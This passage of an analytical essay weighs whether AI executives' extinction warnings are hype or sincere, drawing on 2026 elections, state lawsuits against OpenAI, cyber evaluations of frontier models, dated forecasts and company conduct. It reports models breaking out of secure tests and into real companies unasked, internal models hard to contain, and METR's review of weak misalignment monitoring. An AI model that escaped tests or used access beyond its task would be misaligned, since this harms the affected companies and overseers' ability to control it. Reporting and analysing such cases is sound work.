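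Some present harms may have drawn legislators' attention away from others more than extinction warnings did. Electricity bills and children's chatbots worry voters of both parties, while a person rejected by hiring software may never learn that software was involved.

### What voters and prosecutors did in 2026

The autumn of 2026 was a good test of the hypothesis, because extinction was in the news just before an election. In September, Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei called for a slowdown and Sanders proposed to ban superintelligence. *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* (Janssen, 2026) reported that many politicians wanted immediate action after that week's news from Anthropic. If such warnings crowd out other concerns, candidates should have talked less about jobs and bills in the weeks that followed.

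Candidates in the 2026 midterms still talked a great deal about AI's present harms. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, says that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills blamed on data centres, and children's safety with chatbots. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements on data centres, large technology companies, surveillance or children's safety online in 136 races for Congress or governor. The most common theme was technology companies' connection to the cost of living or to corruption, though a few candidates warned of AI's dangers. By the group's count, Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements mentioning "Big Tech" between 2020 and 2024.

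Tech Oversight campaigns against those companies and wants Democrats to keep attacking them, so it has a reason to make the theme look important. Its researchers also did not search for words such as "extinction" or "superintelligence", so their count does not show how often candidates used them. But a campaign has little reason to spend money on a subject that voters have forgotten. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reported in late October that Democrats were spending another $4 million to test voters' anxiety about AI in four closely fought House districts.

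Lennard argued in 2026 that talk of apocalypse draws the public's attention away from data centres. Ballots are better evidence on this than advertisements, because voters had to make a decision. On 3 November, by CNBC's count, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, and they sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

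Whether or not Altman's warnings about future AI were meant to keep officials away from his present product, at least nine states have sued OpenAI over it. Eight state attorneys general sued on 14 October, following Florida's suit in June, Tech Policy Press reported. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young people and wants to work with the states.

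Concern about present harms might have been even greater without the warnings, but the warnings may also have increased it. Fear of mass unemployment is based largely on forecasts, and Amodei helped spread it by warning about entry-level jobs. A candidate who promised to protect those jobs was relying on the industry's claim about AI's power.

The new Congress will provide another test, since its committees can hold only a limited number of hearings. WilmerHale expects them to examine chip exports, military uses of AI, cyberattacks and how companies test their models before release. It also expects questions about bias, particularly bias that matches foreign governments' messages. If those predictions are right, the committees will have less time for present harms, such as algorithms wrongly refusing people loans, mainly because of China and hacking rather than extinction warnings.

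## Are the claims true, and do the speakers believe them?

If AI were likely to kill everyone, it would be unfair to call a hearing on extinction a distraction. That likelihood depends on what AI can do and how it behaves, not on whether executives mean what they say. Tests of AI models and the record of past forecasts help show whether the claims are true. Private papers, sacrifices and the companies' conduct are mainly evidence of whether the speakers believe them.

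### Two models that companies withheld as dangerous

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The company released a much smaller version and withheld the full one. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), whose authors included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, explains that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce abuse and spam.

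OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was modest by later standards. It did not mention extinction. OpenAI admitted that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and said it was not sure it had made the right decision. It expected that some other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to give people time to discuss the consequences. The digital rights group EFF still complained about the risks of "hinting about dangers without backing them up".

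OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, and the full model after nine months. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the next largest. A team at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", a finding that covered only the smaller versions because the largest was not yet public. The largest caused no known disaster after its release.

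The alarm was exaggerated for GPT-2 itself but more accurate as a forecast. OpenAI expected such models to improve with more computing power and data, and they did. Later models write far more convincing text, and propagandists are among their users.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. Through Project Glasswing, the company offered them up to $100 million in free use. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes an early sceptic who said the announcement "smells overhyped to me" and objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model.

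Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people who had seen little difference between the two models had been comparing GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

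The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Curl is widely audited software, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype", and that its advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

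The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had access. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By December two OpenAI models had broken into a better defended network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had not planted a way in. It ran the models with their safeguards off and nobody actively defending the network, so the result does not show what a criminal could do with the public versions. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency nevertheless told organisations to reassess their defences now.

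Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level, at which a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. AISI's result supports that warning. Someone who had learned from GPT-2 to dismiss such announcements would have been wrong about both Mythos Preview and Astra. But all these tests measure hacking, and a model that can hack well may still be far from able to exterminate humanity.

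### Six dated forecasts

A company's past forecasts are some guide to how far to trust its next one, if they had dates and people can check the results. The six below are among the best known. Elon Musk posted his on X. Amodei made his forecast about code at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and Altman made both of his in blog posts.

| Forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
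| Musk, March 2024: AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | At the end of 2025, AI still failed at many things that an ordinary office worker could do | Wrong |
| Amodei, October 2024: "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 | AI has solved problems that defeated the best mathematicians, but does not yet work alone for weeks in most fields | Not met by early December 2026, though "could" allows for a later date |
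| Altman, January 2025: AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Many programmers began using agents, but most companies' output did not visibly change | Half right |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and might write nearly all of it within twelve | By June 2026, AI wrote nearly all of Anthropic's code | Right about Anthropic, though late, and too early for everyone else |
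| Amodei, May 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years | US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 | Open until 2030 |
| Altman, June 2025: 2026 would probably bring systems that can reach new insights | AI proved and refuted famous mathematical conjectures in autumn 2026 | Right |

The executives were better at predicting what AI would be able to do than how quickly other people's work would change. Amodei himself had explained in *Machines of Loving Grace* that people and their laws slow change. His forecast about jobs may still come true. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The gap is large but much smaller than the loss of half of all such jobs, and AI may not explain all of it.

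Words such as "could" and "may" make several of these forecasts hard to refute. Altman's claim in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI is even harder to refute, because he gave no date for building it. Forecasts with probabilities would make executives easier to judge, since events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Six forecasts are also too few to establish anyone's record, and none of them is about extinction.

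### What researchers expected in 2025

In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them AI researchers. Most respondents (76%) thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Critics of the industry could reasonably cite the figure at the time as evidence that executives were promising more than most experts expected.

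Results from autumn 2026 would have surprised many of those experts. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems. Anthropic then published its own refutation and said an internal Claude model had found the central method without human help. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Computers have checked every step of these proofs, according to Understanding AI and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow.

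The survey's respondents may still have been right about the question they answered. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in ability, and that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders supposed. If so, the progress did not come mainly from scaling up the methods of 2025. Proving theorems is also only one kind of intellectual work, and it suits AI unusually well because a computer can check each step. The survey records what researchers thought in 2025 and is not good evidence that AI is weak now.

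#### What this does to the charge of hype

The proofs refute the claim that AI companies have only a weak product and a good story. Bender's suggestion that the answers to a software test might have been in the training data cannot explain a proof of something nobody had proved before. Her complaint that sellers answer criticism by citing what AI will do is also much weaker now, at least in mathematics and hacking, where they can cite what it already does.

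Other parts of the charge do not depend on AI being weak. A company can still exaggerate what a powerful model does, leave out the prompts behind an alarming anecdote, or use a vague definition of AGI to avoid admitting failure. A chatbot's dangerous advice to a teenager is just as harmful if a related model can prove theorems. Investors may also find a warning of extinction more attractive when the product is powerful.

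The proofs also do not establish that AI is likely to kill everyone. The argument for that has four steps: AI becomes far more capable than people, pursues goals they did not intend, resists correction and succeeds. Someone who had given each step a 50% chance would have put the whole at about 6%. If the autumn's results persuaded that person to raise the first step to 95%, the total would rise to about 12%. Most of the remaining doubt would concern how AI would behave and whether people could stop it.

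There is now some evidence about how AI models behave. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI, wrote in September that models from several developers had hacked their way out of secure tests and into real companies "even though no one asked them to do this". Anthropic told investors that it had found no evidence that its models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Both statements can be true, because a model may break into a computer to finish its assigned task. That fits the prediction that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to acquire resources. But a model breaking rules to finish a test is not evidence that it would resist being switched off, let alone that it would succeed.

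### What the founders wrote in private

Private writing can be better evidence of belief than a speech because the writer is not addressing investors or voters. Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI made much of this writing public. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, accused Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose by pursuing profit.

Some of the documents show that the founders thought carefully about appearances. In November 2015 Musk told Brockman that they needed to announce a much bigger sum than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He suggested $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. Three days before the announcement, he wrote that its whole point was to attract talented staff. OpenAI's founding statement about AI's benefits and dangers was therefore partly a recruitment notice, which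 gave the founders a reason to make it stirring, though a statement of real fear would also have appealed to recruits who shared that fear.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces Brockman's notes from a call in September 2017. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's leading scientist, proposed that a new company's mission should be to "minimize ex risk [existential risk] by building friendly AGI". Musk said that, as they moved away from being purely a non-profit, they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". Sutskever had little reason to invent a fear of extinction for two colleagues who already knew him. Musk's remark shows that he cared how the mission looked, though he may also have believed in it.

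Brockman also asked in his journal that month, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Roytburg, *Musk vs. Altman*, 2026). He testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion by the time of the trial (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). The journal entry is good evidence that he wanted to be rich, but it doesn't show whether he thought AI was dangerous, since he could have wanted wealth and feared disaster at the same time.

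OpenAI's founders questioned one another's sincerity. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman in an email, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", and complained that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. That November, Brockman asked in his notes why Musk, if he really thought AGI would come first and "change everything", would keep his fortune for Mars instead of risking it on AGI. According to the same notes, Musk had by then supplied about 70% of OpenAI's cash donations, so he had put money behind his beliefs, though far less than he could afford.

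A private message can also be a pitch. When Altman told Musk in 2015 that nobody could stop AI, he was writing to a rich man who already feared it and might pay for a laboratory. Musk's text to Altman in February 2023 that "the fate of civilization is at stake" is slightly better evidence of what he believed, because he was defending his attacks on OpenAI, not asking for money. But he founded a competing company, xAI, that same year.

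The documents come from Musk and OpenAI, who each wanted to embarrass the other, and OpenAI published its longer extracts to argue that Musk's lawyers had quoted selectively. Musk's side would have benefited greatly from a note in which Altman or Brockman said the danger was made up, and none has come to light. This is moderate evidence that the founders meant what they said about the risk, but it is no evidence that they put the risk ahead of money or control.

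The trial did not settle who had been honest. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the first question on their form. PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal.

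### What employees have said and given up

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic went public that November, so he gave up shares that he could have hoped would soon make him rich. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His post drew more than 115 million views, which may have brought him influence, but few people would expect to make as much money from campaigning as from such shares.

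Coxon's best-known claim is that the people building AI sincerely fear it, but he described staff at OpenAI and Anthropic differently. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt locked in a race. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* adds that he did not think Anthropic was cutting corners on safety at the time, but feared that competition would eventually make it do so.

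Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling a superintelligence and was not clearly on course to produce such a plan. Marks wrote that more senior employees were more worried.

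Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" weeks before a share sale. Hubinger kept his job, so he lost less by his warning than Coxon did. But a marketing department advertising a powerful product would hardly have added that the company did not know how to make it safe, so the warning was more likely sincere. The admission comes from people who chose to work at a company that attracts believers, so it is not evidence of what researchers elsewhere think, or that the 10% estimate is reliable.

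#### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Amodei, Clark and Kaplan signed the letter. By September it had more than 1,300 signatures.

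The number of signers makes it hard to maintain that concern about AI's speed is only a message for investors. But signing committed them to very little. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter did not call for a stop or a pause, and Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague. A signer could go on training models at full speed until somebody had invented the tools and several governments had agreed to use them. The letter is good evidence that many employees would like a way to slow down, but it gives little reason to think they would give anything up to get one.

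Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests, and some employees thought training should stop. Anthropic had sold its shares to the public five days earlier, so the story came too late to help with that sale, but OpenAI's sale was still to come. Readers cannot examine the models or tell how many employees held these views. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

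### How the companies have behaved

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind its models. It did so when rivals were close and stopping would have been expensive, which is when such a promise matters most. In the same month it refused the Pentagon's terms at considerable risk to its business, so it was evidently willing to lose money over some principles.

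The usual defence is that no company can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a growing consensus among the people building AI. The defence is weaker than it sounds if stopping alone would reduce the risk even slightly. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 20% chance that AI kills all eight billion people, and that closing the company would reduce this to 19.5%. Closing it would save 40 million lives on average. Someone who sincerely accepted those numbers and cared mainly about human survival would close the company. To justify carrying on, the executive has to believe that closing would make no difference or make things worse. Many executives say this, and it is also the most convenient thing for them to believe.

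OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to develop new models while senior figures at both companies have called for restraint. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Nine days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow development and binding rules. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the same month Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. By November Anthropic had a newer flagship, Claude Fable 5.2.

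Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes held back, but not always by choice. Both took steps to pause training while they investigated models that had broken out of tests. But according to Fortune, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials were worried about it. Obeying the government shows little about what a company believes. Anthropic's decision in late November to delay its next training run is better evidence of its beliefs, since no law required it, although it came after the company's record share sale, when it could more easily afford to wait.

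Outsiders have judged the companies poorly prepared for the dangers the companies themselves warn about. eWeek reports that in the summer of 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic an overall grade of C+, the highest of any company it assessed, and OpenAI a C. It gave both a D+ for existential safety.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a more detailed assessment on 20 October. It reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (a model having goals that differ from what people intend). METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the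 report, METR also thought that the company monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested.

A company that wanted only to look careful would have been reluctant to show METR those examples, so the review is some evidence of good faith. It also gives a reason to take the danger seriously whether or not anyone is sincere. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. That basis for reassurance weakens as models become more capable. METR assessed the risk as of July, and Axios reported that by late November Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than any they had released.
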